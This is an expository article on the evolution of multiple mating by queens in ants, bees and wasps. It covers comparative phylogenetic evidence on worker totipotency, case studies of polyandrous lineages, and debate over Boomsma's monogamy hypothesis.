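For the second prediction, Hughes and colleagues scored each species 1 if its workers were totipotent and 0 if they were not, then compared these scores with the queens' mating habits. None of the species with high polyandry had totipotent workers.

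A simple count of species would exaggerate the evidence. All honeybees, for example, are highly polyandrous and have workers that cannot mate. They probably inherited both traits from one ancestor, so together they amount to roughly one piece of evidence. Hughes and colleagues therefore used phylogenetically independent contrasts, a method that the biologist Joseph Felsenstein published in 1985.

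The method analyses differences between relatives instead of the species' own values. *Epistasis between antibiotic resistance mutations and genetic background shape the fitness effect*, a study of bacteria, explains how it works with three species. The method first takes the difference between the two closest relatives, then the difference between the third species and the average of those two. It continues in this way down the tree. If two traits evolve together, a large difference in one should tend to go with a large difference in the other. Two closely related honeybee species that are alike in both traits add almost no evidence.

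Three comparisons came out statistically significant:

- Queens were less likely to mate with more than one male in species with totipotent workers (*F*(1,184) = 7.53, *P* = 0.007).
- Queens in those species also had fewer effective mates (*F*(1,174) = 6.42, *P* = 0.012).
- Totipotent workers were rarer in polyandrous species than in monandrous ones (*F*(1,217) = 5.91, *P* = 0.016).

*F* compares the variation that the relationship explains with the variation it leaves unexplained, and the second number in brackets depends on how many comparisons were available. *P* is the probability that a relationship at least this strong would appear if the two traits were unrelated and the method's assumptions held, which differs from the meaning of the probabilities in the earlier table. A value of 0.007 means about seven times in a thousand.

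The relationships are weak, with the three *F* values corresponding to roughly 4, 4 and 3 per cent of variation explained. This counts against kin selection theory less than it might seem, because the theory predicts only that workers' loss of mating ability allows polyandry, not that polyandry will follow. Stingless bees, whose workers cannot mate and whose queens take one mate, weaken the correlation without contradicting the theory. The absence of species that combine high polyandry with totipotent workers is more telling.

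The exact *P* values are less trustworthy than that absence. *Shedding light on the 'dark side' of phylogenetic comparative methods* (Cooper, Thomas and FitzJohn, 2016) lists three main assumptions behind independent contrasts: the tree has the right shape, its branches have the right lengths, and the traits evolve by Brownian motion, in which small random changes accumulate steadily over time. Totipotency scored as 1 or 0 cannot change in small steps, so it fits the third assumption poorly.

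### The order in three lineages

A correlation between living species does not show which trait changed first, so Hughes and colleagues reconstructed worker totipotency on the same tree. Five lineages (the sphecid wasps, the three groups of sweat bees and the hover wasps) provide no evidence about the order, because all their females are still totipotent. Only the other three lineages contain workers that have lost the ability to mate.

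Workers appear to have lost the ability to mate earliest in the corbiculate bees. Hughes and colleagues put the probability that workers in the group's common ancestor were totipotent at 0.015. Within the group, only honeybees are highly polyandrous; stingless bees are monandrous, and bumblebees were ancestrally. On this reconstruction, workers lost the ability to mate before honeybee queens began mating with many males.

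The common ancestor of paper wasps and vespine wasps, the group that includes yellowjackets and hornets, very probably had totipotent workers (probability 0.969), as paper wasps do today. For the vespines' own common ancestor, the probability is only 0.015, so workers lost totipotency between the two. Polyandry evolved later, within the vespines.

The ancestral ant also had totipotent workers, with an estimated probability of 0.983. Workers lost totipotency at or near the base of the non-ponerine ants (all ants outside the subfamily Ponerinae), and several branches of that group later evolved polyandry independently. Workers also lost it early in the evolution of the polyandrous members of *Pachycondyla*, a ponerine genus. The starting point is less certain than the first estimate implies, since Turner and colleagues, using four categories of worker fertility, estimated the probability of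 full fertility in the ancestral ant at 0.59, with an interval from below 0.01 to 0.97.

Hughes and colleagues wrote that workers in the three lineages lost totipotency "prior to or concurrently with the evolution of polyandry". The word "concurrently" reflects a limit of the method, which estimates the state of each ancestor at a branching point. If both traits changed between one branching point and the next, living species cannot be used to tell which changed first. This seems to have happened in *Pachycondyla*. In the other cases, workers lost totipotency on an earlier stretch of the tree than the one where polyandry evolved.

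The same paper later includes the stronger claim that polyandry seems to have evolved after lineages could no longer return from colony life. The analysis does not fully support this, because it did not test whether lineages could go back. The word "after" also leaves out the possibility that both changes happened together. Scientific American went further and reported that workers in polyandrous lineages were permanently sterile, although honeybee workers are not.

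The nine polyandrous branches also provide fewer than nine independent tests of what workers had to lose before polyandry evolved. They trace back to about four losses of totipotency: one in the corbiculate bees, one in the vespine wasps and two in the ants. Several groups of ants evolved polyandry separately but inherited their unmated workers from the same ancestor.

### How the species were scored

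The reconstructed order is only as reliable as the scores, and direct evidence on whether workers can mate was missing for some species. For those species, Hughes and colleagues assumed that workers could not mate if they differed in form from queens. They reasoned that the loss of mating ability almost always comes with the evolution of distinct workers.

That assumption has exceptions, such as *Harpegnathos*. Such an error would also favour the hypothesis, because it would misclassify a species whose workers can mate as one whose workers cannot. Turner and colleagues later found that ant queens with more effective mates tend to be larger relative to their workers, but that the size gap did not predict workers' reproductive potential in the 32 species they could compare. That is a small sample, and they measured size rather than form. Still, using appearance to judge mating ability could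 create part of the correlation that the contrasts detected.

A wrong score for bumblebees could change the inferred order. The rule would class their workers as unable to mate, although Zhuang and colleagues showed that some can. If they count as able to mate, the ancestor of all corbiculate bees may have had totipotent workers. Honeybee workers could then have lost totipotency on the honeybees' own branch, where polyandry also arose, and the loss would be classed as happening "concurrently with" polyandry instead of "prior to" it.

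That would still leave no species with both high polyandry and totipotent workers. A yellowjacket species could be one if workers in the polyandrous genus *Vespula* proved able to mate and produce daughters.

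## The lineages in which queens came to mate with many males

*The Evolution of Multiple Mating in Army Ants* (Kronauer, Johnson and Boomsma, 2007) lists only six groups whose queens always mate with several males: honeybees, *Vespula* yellowjackets, leaf-cutting ants, *Pogonomyrmex* harvester ants, army ants and the desert ant *Cataglyphis cursor*. These groups are scattered across the family tree, and the queens of their closest relatives often mate with only one male.

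Estimates of how many species have queens that mate with many males differ widely. Lago, Nora and colleagues (2023), in *Positive selection in cytochrome P450 genes is associated with gonad phenotype*, report that queens mate with more than three males in only 0.2 per cent of the known species of colony-living ants, bees and wasps. In *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants*, queens have more than two effective mates in 33 per cent of the ant species covered. The thresholds differ, but the gap is probably mainly due to which species are included. Nobody has counted mates in most species, and the first figure seems to include all of those as species with few mates. The second covers only species with data, and biologists may have preferred to study colonies in which they suspected many fathers.

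The table gives the position for each group. "Loss" means the workers' loss of mating ability.

| Lineage | Effective mates | Workers | Which change came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybees | About 13 to 20 | Cannot mate, can have sons | Loss, or both on the same branch |
| *Vespula* yellowjackets | About 1.5 to 3.1 in five species | Not known to mate, but have an intact spermatheca | Loss, if workers really cannot mate |
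| Army ants | About 6 to 25 | Cannot mate | Loss, by an unknown margin |
| Harvester ants | Above 2 | Cannot mate | Loss |
| *Cataglyphis* desert ants | About 1 to 8 (a plain count of fathers) | Cannot mate, can have sons and in some species daughters | Loss |
| Leaf-cutting ants | About 4 in *Acromyrmex echinatior* | Cannot mate, almost never breed beside a living queen | Loss, by a wide margin |

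### Honeybees and yellowjackets

In every honeybee species, queens mate with many males. For the western honeybee, Lago and colleagues give average effective mate numbers of 13 to 20, with a range of 8 to 32. In all other social bees, females mate with one male or very few, and no living honeybee species has an intermediate number. The whole increase therefore took place on the single branch leading to the honeybees.

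The workers' loss of mating ability may also have occurred on the honeybees' own branch. Hughes and colleagues placed it earlier, in the common ancestor of honeybees, bumblebees and stingless bees. But Lago and colleagues treat orchid bees as the honeybees' closest relatives, and orchid bee females live alone or in very simple societies. They also describe the large colonies of honeybees and stingless bees, with their distinct castes, as having evolved independently. If both points are right, the ancestor that honeybees share with orchid bees may have had no unmated workers. Alternatively, orchid bees descend from a species with such workers and gave up colony life, which would be a striking reversal. An ancestor without unmated workers would put both the loss and polyandry on the honeybees' branch, as would the evidence that some bumblebee workers can mate. Honeybees, the most familiar example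 of high polyandry, would then support only the weaker half of the claim that the loss came before polyandry "or at the same time".

Yellowjacket species are useful to compare because they differ a good deal in mate number. Loope, Chien and Juhl (2014), in *Colony size is linked to paternity frequency and paternity skew*, genotyped about 20 females from each of 10 to 12 colonies in five North American species. Four belong to the *Vespula rufa* group, which has small colonies, and had average effective mate numbers of 1.51, 1.72, 1.89 and 2.12. The fifth, *Vespula flavopilosa*, belongs to the *Vespula vulgaris* group and averaged 3.07. In the related genus *Dolichovespula*, most of the workers in a colony share one father.

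A cut-off at two effective mates can be arbitrary, as in the *rufa* group. *Vespula vidua*, at 2.12, counts as highly polyandrous and *Vespula consobrina*, at 1.89, does not, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for each species extends well to both sides of two. The date at which "high polyandry" began in yellowjackets therefore depends partly on the cut-off. With either date, it began after workers lost totipotency, which Hughes and colleagues placed further back, in the common ancestor of yellowjackets and hornets.

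### Army ants, harvester ants and desert ants

Army ants hunt in massed raids and move their nests when they have used up the prey nearby. Their queens have no wings and never leave the colony's protection, and males fly in from other colonies to mate with them. A colony reproduces by splitting in two.

Kronauer and colleagues worked out the fathers of 541 workers from ten colonies of *Neivamyrmex nigrescens*, an army ant of Arizona and northern Mexico, and found an average of 12.8 effective mates per queen. *Aenictus laeviceps*, from Malaysia, had 18.8. Earlier work had found 12.9 for *Eciton burchellii* in the American tropics and 15.9 for *Dorylus molestus* in Africa. Old World and New World army ants separated about 105 to 110 million years ago. Because both groups have such high numbers, Kronauer and colleagues infer that multiple mating evolved once in army ants, in their common ancestor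 or earlier. Barth, Moritz and Kraus (2014), in *The Evolution of Extreme Polyandry in Social Insects*, added five species from southern Mexico, with estimates for individual queens ranging from about 6 to 25.

The order is less secure in army ants than a single early origin might suggest. Ant workers lost the ability to mate at or near the base of the non-ponerine ants, which include army ants, so that loss should have come before polyandry. But army ants have the oldest known polyandry in the ants, and "at or before" doesn't limit how early it arose, because the comparison included mating data only for army ants. The two changes could have been closer together in army ants than in any other ant lineage in the table.

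Not all army ants have kept multiple mating. Queens of *Neivamyrmex carolinensis* mate with only one or two males, and their colonies have several queens instead, as Barth and colleagues note. Relatedness in such a colony can still be low because the workers have different mothers.

Multiple mating evolved once in harvester ants, and the descendants kept it. Harvester ants inherited their unmated workers from the same distant ancestor as army ants and leaf-cutters did.

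*Cataglyphis* desert ants are far more changeable. In *Evolution of reproductive traits in Cataglyphis desert ants*, Aron, Mardulyn and Leniaud (2016) built a family tree of the genus from four genes and combined it with existing knowledge of reproduction in 22 species. The average number of fathers per colony ranged from 1.07 in *C. hispanica* to 8.50 in *C. savignyi*. These are plain counts, so the effective numbers are lower, though not always by much. *Social and Population Structure in the Ant Cataglyphis emmae* reports 3.0 fathers and an average relatedness of 0.43 between workers, which the sister equation converts to about 2.8 effective mates.

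Aron and colleagues infer that queens in the genus's common ancestor mated with several males. Nearly single mating now occurs in two separate groups of species, both of which also include species whose queens usually have two or more mates. If this reconstruction is right, free-living ants have gone back to one mate, or close to it, at least twice. In 2007, Kronauer and colleagues knew of only one return to single mating in the polyandrous lineages, in a parasite.

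It is unclear whether polyandry began in the ancestor of *Cataglyphis* or earlier, because Aron and colleagues had no mating data for the two closest genera, which they used to root their tree. *Cataglyphis* workers have kept their ovaries in every species studied and can lay eggs that become males. In some species, workers in queenless colonies also produce daughters from unfertilised eggs, as Cape honeybees do.

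The list of six groups is also incomplete. Lecocq de Pletincx and Aron (2020), in *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)*, studied 13 colonies of a heat-loving ant from central Australia. Each colony had one queen, and the queens had mated with an average of 3 males, for an effective mating number of 2.82. Some of the males in these colonies were workers' sons, although the queen was still laying. Nobody had studied colony genetics in this genus before, and multiple mating may well turn up in other genera too.

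### The fungus-growing ants

Leaf-cutting ants belong to a tribe of ants that grow fungus for food. The tribe is the best place to study the order of events because several genera that branched off at different stages survive. The earliest branches have small, short-lived colonies, and their fungi can also live without ants. Four later genera, the "higher" fungus-growers, depend on specialised fungi that the ants propagate as clones. Two of them, *Atta* and *Acromyrmex*, are the leaf-cutters, which feed their gardens large amounts of fresh vegetation.

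Biologists knew that queens in the early genera mated with one male and that leaf-cutter queens mated with several. If the switch came with the specialised fungi, queens of all four higher genera should mate with several males. If it came later, with leaf-cutting, queens of the other two higher genera, *Trachymyrmex* and *Sericomyrmex*, should still mate with only one.

Villesen, Murakami and colleagues (2002), in *Identifying the transition between single and multiple mating of queens*, settled the matter by comparing highly variable stretches of DNA. They found one late and abrupt change, in the common ancestor of *Atta* and *Acromyrmex*:

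| Genera | Fungus garden | Queen's mates |
|---|---|---|
| *Apterostigma*, *Cyphomyrmex*, *Myrmicocrypta* | Less specialised fungi | One |
| *Trachymyrmex*, *Sericomyrmex* | Specialised, clonal fungi | One |
| *Acromyrmex*, *Atta* | Specialised, clonal fungi fed on fresh vegetation | Always several |

Fungus-growing ants show the longest gap in the record between workers losing the ability to mate and queens mating with many males. According to the reconstruction of worker mating, workers had lost this ability long before any ant grew fungus. Queens still mated with one male while the early fungus-growing genera branched off, and continued to do so after the ants had taken up specialised crops. The loss of worker mating therefore did not quickly lead queens to take more mates.

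The change to multiple mating may not have been abrupt. No living genus lies between exclusively single and exclusively multiple mating, but genera with a mixture could have existed and died out. The evolutionary tree also cannot separate multiple mating from the other changes on the same branch. Villesen and colleagues point out that the leaf-cutters' ancestor also acquired a new food source for its gardens, much larger colonies and workers of more varied form.

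The 15 colonies of the leaf-cutter *Acromyrmex echinatior* that Stürup and colleagues studied all had between 2.5 and 5.7 effective mates per queen, so the average of 3.88 does not depend on a few extreme colonies. But if a queen used up one male's sperm before starting on the next, the workers alive at any one time would be mostly full sisters, however many fathers the colony had over its lifetime. To check this, Stürup and colleagues compared workers born about two months apart in nine colonies, workers collected over as much as 13 months in four, and eggs laid up to 29 months apart in three. The fathers' shares did not change significantly in any colony, which shows that workers in this species live among half-sisters.

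#### *Acromyrmex insinuator*

*Acromyrmex insinuator* is the closest relative of *A. echinatior* and also its parasite. It is an inquiline, an ant that spends its whole life in another species' colonies, has few or no workers of its own and leaves the host's workers to raise its young. Dahan and Rabeling (2022), in *Multi-queen breeding is associated with the origin of inquiline social parasitism*, estimate that ants have evolved this way of life at least 40 times. They report that the evidence in *Acromyrmex* favours an origin within the host species.

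Sumner, Hughes and Pedersen (2004), in *Ant parasite queens revert to mating singly*, found that queens of a parasitic ant mate with one male, while queens of its leaf-cutter host mate with up to a dozen. Since the parasite evolved recently from within the leaf-cutters, its ancestors almost certainly had many mates, and its single mating is a rapid return to the older habit.

Sumner and colleagues conclude that the costs of polyandry are probably specific to a free-living life. That is hard to follow, because a queen freed from those costs would have less reason to stop mating with many males. The return to single mating makes more sense if the benefits depend on living free. A parasite with hardly any workers gains little from their having different fathers, so even a small cost would select against extra matings. The yellowjacket *Vespula flavopilosa* fits this explanation. It is a social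 parasite only some of the time and has hundreds of workers of its own, and its queens still average about three effective mates.

In the parasite, only queen mating reversed. The species has almost no workers, so it can't be used to test whether workers can regain the ability to mate. In its lineage, workers were unmated before queens came to mate with many males, and queens later returned to mating with one. This history is consistent with the claim about order, which restricts when high polyandry can appear but not whether it lasts.

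### Lineages that lost worker mating and kept few mates

Stingless bees are the clearest evidence that workers' loss of the ability to mate is not enough to produce polyandry. They have large colonies, distinct castes and workers that cannot mate, yet their queens mate with one male. The genus *Melipona* is especially strong evidence because its colonies share two unusual traits with those of honeybees and army ants: they reproduce by splitting, and they raise far more males than new queens.

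Kronauer and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. A bee develops as a female if she has two different versions of a sex-determining gene. If a queen mates with a male who carries one of her own versions, half of the eggs fertilised with his sperm become sterile males instead of workers. A queen with one mate therefore has a small risk of producing many sterile males, while a queen with many mates often produces a few but rarely many. Honeybee workers can remove these larvae early, so a few do little harm. Stingless bees fill each brood cell with food and seal it as soon as the queen has laid, so even a few are a serious loss. On this account, stingless bees do better with one mate, and their workers kill a queen who produces sterile males and raise a sister to replace her. The idea fits the facts about both groups of bees, although Kronauer and colleagues had no direct evidence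 that army ants produce such males.

Most bumblebee queens also mate once. The exceptions are mainly in the subgenus *Pyrobombus*, and even there polyandry is usually slight. In the tree bumblebee, *Bombus hypnorum*, a queen may have between one and six mates, and *Spatial ecology of a range‐expanding bumble bee pollinator* cites populations in which between 0 and 67 per cent of queens had more than one. Bumblebees are weaker evidence than stingless bees, however, because it is doubtful that bumblebee workers ever fully lost the ability to mate. Some can mate if they spend their first days away from the nest.

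Ants provide the most cases of lineages that lost worker mating and never took up high polyandry. In the sample with mating data, 31 per cent of species have singly mated queens, another 36 per cent average between one and two effective mates, and the remaining 33 per cent have high polyandry. Turner and colleagues found workers that can produce both sons and daughters in only 11 per cent of species. If the two samples are typical of ants in general, subtracting the 33 and 11 per cent from the total leaves at least 56 per cent of species in which workers cannot mate and queens have no more than two effective mates. The six groups in the first table are exceptions to this common pattern.

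### Workers that can mate and queens with more than one mate

The claim about order would fail if some species had both high polyandry and workers able to mate. Possible counterexamples are species with totipotent helpers whose queens sometimes mate with more than one male, including some sweat bees, some *Polistes* paper wasps and the Indian paper wasp *Ropalidia marginata*.

Arithmetic rules out many of these cases. A queen with two mates can never have more than two effective mates, and she reaches two only if the males father equal numbers of offspring. A third mate can raise the figure above two, but only if paternity is fairly even. If one male fathers two-thirds of the daughters and the other two father a sixth each, the squared shares add up to 4/9 + 1/36 + 1/36 = 1/2, so the effective number is exactly two. If the first male fathers more than two-thirds, the effective number falls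 below two.

Sweat bee queens mate with one male or, very rarely, two, according to Hughes and colleagues, so they cannot exceed two effective mates. The one colony-living sphecid wasp in the comparison mates with a single male. Nothing in the way paper wasps live limits a queen to two males, yet in the 267-species comparison, no species with totipotent workers, paper wasps included, had more than two effective mates. Multiple mating by *Ropalidia* or *Polistes* queens would therefore be a counterexample to this pattern only if the offspring of individual queens regularly had more than two effective fathers.

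Average relatedness in the nest is a poor substitute for that measurement, because the same value can result from many fathers or from a change of mother, and mated females in a *Polistes* colony may breed one after another. Suppose half of the workers in a nest are daughters of one female, half are daughters of the full sister who replaced her, and each mother mated once. Workers with the same mother are related by 0.75. Workers with different mothers are cousins, related by 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.19, the chance that a gene came from the mother, that her sister shares it and that the sister passed it on. The average is about 0.47. Anyone who assumed a single mother would calculate 2.3 effective mates from that average and wrongly classify the wasp as highly polyandrous.

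A more serious challenge has appeared among bumblebees in Japan. Growers introduced the European buff-tailed bumblebee, *Bombus terrestris*, in 1991, and it has since gone wild on the northern island of Hokkaido. It mates with a native bumblebee, *Bombus hypocrita sapporoensis*, and the eggs from these matings die. A native queen who mates with a European male can raise workers only if she also mates with a male of her own species.

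Inokuchi and colleagues found that native queens in central Hokkaido had an average of 3.61 mates, and 16 of the 18 had more than one. Another subspecies of the same bee lives on Japan's main island, where the invader has not noticeably established itself, and its queens had all mated once. The invaders have also changed. Buff-tailed queens mate singly in Europe, but in central Hokkaido five of the ten studied had more than one mate, and the average was 1.70. No genetic study had measured how many mates the native queens had before the invasion, so the change in them is inferred from their relatives.

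The figure of 3.61 counts mates without correcting for their shares of paternity. If paternity were as uneven as in *Acromyrmex echinatior*, where the effective number of mates is 64 per cent of the actual number, the figure would correspond to about 2.3 effective mates, just over the threshold for high polyandry. If workers of the Hokkaido subspecies can also mate, as some other bumblebee workers can, the subspecies would combine high polyandry with workers that have not lost the ability to mate.

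This exception might not last. Mating with the wrong species harms both kinds of bumblebee, and Inokuchi and colleagues expect that selection may lead them to tell each other apart, after which their queens could go back to mating with only one male.

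## Why single mating came first

In every lineage for which Hughes and colleagues had data, queens most likely mated with one male when colonies first evolved. Jacobus Boomsma, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had proposed a reason in 2007, now called the monogamy hypothesis. It holds that permanent worker castes could arise only in families founded by one female and one male paired for life. Boomsma developed the idea in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality* (2009) and a 2022 book.

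### The premises

The argument concerns a young female who could either leave and breed or stay and help her mother.

1. Selection favours staying only if the siblings she adds are worth more than the offspring she gives up, with each weighted by her relatedness to them.
2. If her mother mates with one male for life, her average relatedness is 0.5 to her siblings and 0.5 to her own offspring.
3. Relatedness then cancels out. Any gain from helping is enough, however small, if it lasts for the whole lives of entire generations of helpers.
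4. If her siblings have several fathers, a small gain is not enough. Helping pays only in favourable conditions, and selection keeps daughters able to leave when conditions change.

The first premise is Hamilton's rule, and the second follows from arithmetic. Bourke describes a daughter in such a family as genetically indifferent between rearing siblings and producing offspring.

The hypothesis requires a lasting gain because it is about permanent workers. A daughter who can still mate can help in a bad year and leave in a good one. Losing the ability to mate removes that choice, so selection should favour the loss only when the choice has become nearly worthless. When all the daughters have the same father, a small but reliable advantage to helping can make the choice nearly worthless.

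The claim that single mating was "necessary" depends on the fourth premise, which is the weakest of the four. It assumes that the gains from helping were small when castes first evolved.

The pairing also has to be for life. Suppose a mother mates with one male before her first brood and another before her second. She never has two mates at once, but a daughter who helps with the second brood raises only half-siblings. They are related to her by 0.25, so she must add two of them for each offspring she gives up. In *A unified model of Hymenopteran preadaptations that trigger the evolutionary transition*, Quiñones and Pen (2017) found that the number of siblings needed doubles in the same way when females change mates between broods. Ants, bees and wasps avoid the problem by storing sperm for life. Quiñones and Pen credit the royal chamber inside the nest with a similar effect in the higher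 termites.

### How much a helper must add

A worker's average relatedness to her siblings, 0.25 + 0.25/*k* for *k* effective mates, is the same as (*k* + 1)/4*k*. Dividing 0.5, her relatedness to her own offspring, by this gives the number of siblings she must add for each offspring she gives up:

*b*/*c* > 0.5 ÷ [(*k* + 1)/4*k*] = 2*k*/(*k* + 1).

This generalizes the earlier thresholds of 1 for one mate, 1.33 for two and about 1.82 for ten. The thresholds are the same in termites, where full siblings are related by 0.5 and half-siblings by 0.25.

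The hypothesis therefore does not require haplodiploidy to favour eusociality, and the latest evidence suggests that any such effect is small. *No Evidence That Haplodiploidy Favours the Evolution of Eusociality* (Bonifacii, Bell-Roberts and colleagues) examined 5,678 insect species and compared ten haplodiploid groups with their closest relatives. Colony life was more common in the haplodiploid group in three comparisons and more common in its relatives in one, while the other six showed no difference. Bonifacii and colleagues acknowledge that ten comparisons could easily miss a modest effect, but they found no sign of a strong one.

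The threshold rises smoothly from 1, with no sudden jump at the second mate. In the bumblebee *Bombus impatiens*, with its average of 1.075 effective mates, a helper would have to add only 3.6 per cent more siblings than the offspring she gave up. The formula can also be turned round to give the number of mates that a given gain allows:

| Extra siblings per offspring given up | Helping pays below this many effective mates |
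|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.02 |
| 5 per cent | 1.11 |
| 20 per cent | 1.5 |
| 50 per cent | 3 |

Single mating was necessary for practical purposes if the first permanent workers raised their mothers' output by 1 per cent, but queens could have had two mates from the start if the increase was 50 per cent. Algebra cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

### Permanent castes only

Boomsma (2025) argues in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera* that the hypothesis was only ever about how queens and workers came to develop differently before adulthood. By his account, it does not cover wasp or bird societies in which a female helps or breeds depending on conditions. Many biologists have taken it to cover every insect society with helpers, which is understandable because both Boomsma's 2009 paper and the comparison of 267 species have "eusociality" in their titles.

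The confusion has prolonged the argument. Nonacs (2019), in *Hamilton's rule is essential but insufficient for understanding monogamy's role*, considers monogamy the best example of the continuing controversy over inclusive fitness. He describes disputes about steps as early as a daughter's first decision to stay or leave and as late as the appearance of physical castes. Single mating could matter a great deal for one step and little for the other.

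In *Monogamous sperm storage and permanent worker sterility in a long-lived ambrosia beetle*, Smith, Kent and colleagues give a slightly different version of the hypothesis, in which permanently unmated workers can evolve only after siblings have reached the highest possible relatedness. Their beetle, *Austroplatypus incompertus*, supports this version because its helpers never mate and its breeding females store the sperm of one male. It has no physical castes, however, so it falls outside Boomsma's 2025 version.

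Counterexamples among sweat bees and paper wasps don't count against Boomsma's narrower version, but less evidence supports it. Five of the eight lineages in the 2008 comparison never evolved workers that cannot mate, so single mating in their ancestors no longer counts in its favour. Bonifacii and colleagues infer 16 origins of colony life in their sample under a broad definition, but only six origins of superorganisms. Even if single mating preceded all six, that would be too few cases to show that it was necessary.

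### Workers that stop laying eggs

Olejarz and colleagues presented their 2015 model as a direct challenge to the hypothesis. Workers in the model cannot mate but lay male eggs, and a mutation stops some of them from laying. As more workers stop, the queen produces a larger share of the colony's males, and the colony may raise more young queens and males in total.

The mutation is recessive, so a worker stops laying only if she inherits it from both parents. While the mutation is rare, nearly all such workers are in colonies where a queen with one copy has mated with a male who carries it. Half of her workers stop laying if he was her only mate, and a quarter if he was one of two.

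Let *p*₀ be the queen's share of the males when every worker lays, and *p*₁/₄ her share when a quarter of the workers have stopped. For the mutation to spread, the colony's output relative to a normal colony must exceed

one mate, half the workers not laying: (6 + 2*p*₀)/(5 + 3*p*₀)

two mates, a quarter not laying: (6 + 3*p*₀)/(5 + 3*p*₀ + *p*₁/₄).

Olejarz and colleagues give an example in which the queen's share is 0.8 at first and 0.9 once a quarter of the workers have stopped laying. For non-laying workers to evolve, colony output must then rise by more than 2.7 per cent if the queen mates once, or 1.2 per cent if she mates twice. If output rises linearly with the proportion of workers that have stopped, up to a gain of 5 per cent when all have, a colony with one father gains 2.5 per cent because half its workers stop, and a colony with two fathers gains 1.25 per cent because a quarter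 do. Non-laying workers can therefore evolve under double mating but not under single mating.

Davies and Gardner reran the model in 2018 and made two objections. The first was that Olejarz and colleagues allowed only mutations that act in every worker with two copies. In a colony with one father, such a mutation stops half of the workers from laying, which is too many if the colony does best when a quarter have stopped. A mutation that acts in only half of the workers with two copies would stop exactly a quarter. Once mutations of every strength can arise, single mating no longer has this disadvantage.

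Their other objection was that some of the sterility in the model is spiteful. In the example above, workers produce 20 per cent of the males at first. If a quarter of them stop laying and the rest carry on as before, the remaining workers should still produce 15 per cent. They produce only 10 per cent, so each worker that stops laying also reduces the number of sons her sisters have. This loss does less harm to the spread of her genes when the colony has more fathers, because the lost nephews are less closely related to her.

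Removing spite from the example reverses the result. If the remaining workers keep laying at their old rate, the queen's share rises only to 0.85 and the threshold for two mates becomes 1.018. If output rises linearly with sterility, full sterility would have to raise output by about 7.3 per cent under double mating, compared with 5.4 per cent under single mating.

Davies and Gardner also ran 500,000 random cases without this kind of spite, testing dominant and recessive mutations of many strengths. Sterility could invade under single mating alone in about 36,000 cases and under double mating alone in none. When they allowed spite, sterility could invade under double mating alone in about 4,600 of another 500,000 cases. Because a mutation that starts to spread may never become common, they then looked at where evolution would end up. In one example, the stable proportion of sterile workers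 was 0.690 with one mate, 0.576 with two, 0.515 with three and 0.476 with four.

The reply succeeds, though Davies and Gardner acknowledge that if every available mutation were dominant, double mating could still favor worker sterility more than single mating does in some cases. There is little reason to think that real mutations are so restricted.

The original model covers a later step in the evolution of workers than the monogamy hypothesis does. Its workers give up only sons, whereas the hypothesis concerns the earlier step, in which daughters who could have had offspring of both sexes became workers. Davies and Gardner modelled that earlier step separately and found that single mating favoured it with or without haplodiploidy.

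### Mothers who underfeed their daughters

A more relevant challenge is that mothers and daughters benefit from helping under different conditions. A mother is related to her own offspring by 0.5 and to her daughter's offspring by 0.25, so she gains if a helper adds more than half an offspring for each grandchild lost, however many mates she has had. The daughter gains only if she adds more than one sibling for each offspring she gives up when her mother has mated once, or more than 1.33 when there are two fathers. Between the mother's threshold and the daughter's, helping benefits the mother but not the daughter. If mothers could control whether their daughters helped, the number of fathers would matter much less.

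In *Maternal manipulation of offspring size can trigger the evolution of eusociality*, Rees-Baylis, Pen and Kreider (2024) simulated mothers that get their daughters to help by producing small ones. Each simulation had 1,000 nests and ran for a million years. Females produced one brood in spring and another in summer, and spring daughters could either breed or help their mothers with the summer brood. At the start of the simulation, almost all spring daughters left. Mothers could evolve to produce larger or smaller daughters, and daughters could evolve to stay or leave according to their size. In the main version, small females collected more food as helpers than as breeders.

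Mothers and daughters then evolved as follows:

- With no handicap for small females, helping evolved when females had fewer than about 1.3 mates on average.
- With the handicap and maternal control of size, colonies with helpers evolved at up to 1.4 mates.
- At 1.5 mates and above, larger daughters left and smaller ones stayed. With a stronger handicap, helping took over completely.

Helpers averaged 2.83 on the model's size scale when females mated with two males, compared with 4.15 under single mating. Mothers had evolved to produce daughters who were better off staying. This fits Hamilton's rule, because a stunted daughter gives up less by helping instead of breeding. If her mother reduces her breeding prospects by more than a quarter without making her a worse helper, *b*/*c* exceeds the threshold of 1.33.

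But the phrase "promiscuous species" overstates the result. An average of 1.3 mates means that 30 per cent of females mated twice, which gives an effective number of mates of only about 1.18 and a threshold of 1.08. The highest average in the main simulations, two mates, is still low polyandry by the usual definition. Even at that value, 14 of the 20 simulations stayed solitary, and the other six produced a mixture of helpers and breeders.

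Rees-Baylis and colleagues cite two bee species in which helpers tend to be smaller than breeders and some females mate more than once. About mating, they report that 20 per cent of nests are polyandrous in *Halictus rubicundus* and 9.4 per cent in *Ceratina calcarata*. If those females mate twice, the averages are about 1.2 and 1.1 mates per female, low enough for helping to evolve in the model without manipulation.

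#### The replies

da Silva (2024), in *Eusocial workers must evolve before maternal control*, objects to the order of events. If daughters do not already respond to being small by staying and helping, a mother who underfeeds them just produces poor breeders, and selection works against her. Helping must therefore come first, and kin selection has to explain it. He suggests that daughters first delayed leaving because conditions were bad or because they might inherit the nest, and that they helped while they waited. Mothers could have begun to coerce them later, and that could in turn have allowed multiple mating.

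Rees-Baylis and colleagues answered in *Reply to da Silva* (2024) that helping can emerge without having evolved earlier as an adaptation. Their simulations do start with a little helping, since each daughter has a 3 per cent chance of staying. Whether solitary insects had a similar tendency is an empirical question, but the idea isn't far-fetched, because helping uses much the same behaviour as caring for one's own young. A daughter who failed to leave might therefore have helped without any new adaptation.

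Da Silva also doubts the result at 1.3 mates, which depends on some spring males surviving to mate with summer females. Summer males then find fewer mates, so a helper's summer brothers matter less to the spread of her genes and her sisters matter more. Quiñones and Pen calculated that in the extreme case where only sisters counted, the threshold would fall to 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds, under single mating and would be 0.5/0.5, or 1, with two mates. Da Silva sees no evidence that this mechanism contributed to the evolution of workers. It also cannot work in carpenter bees, which mate after winter instead of before it.

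Boomsma objects more broadly that the simulations describe something that never happened, because multiple mating is at most a fringe phenomenon in the relevant groups of bees and wasps. He adds that the life cycle in the model resembles that of sweat bees, which never evolved castes that differ before adulthood. He accepts that mothers may manipulate helpers who can still breed, but denies that coercion can establish a permanent caste.

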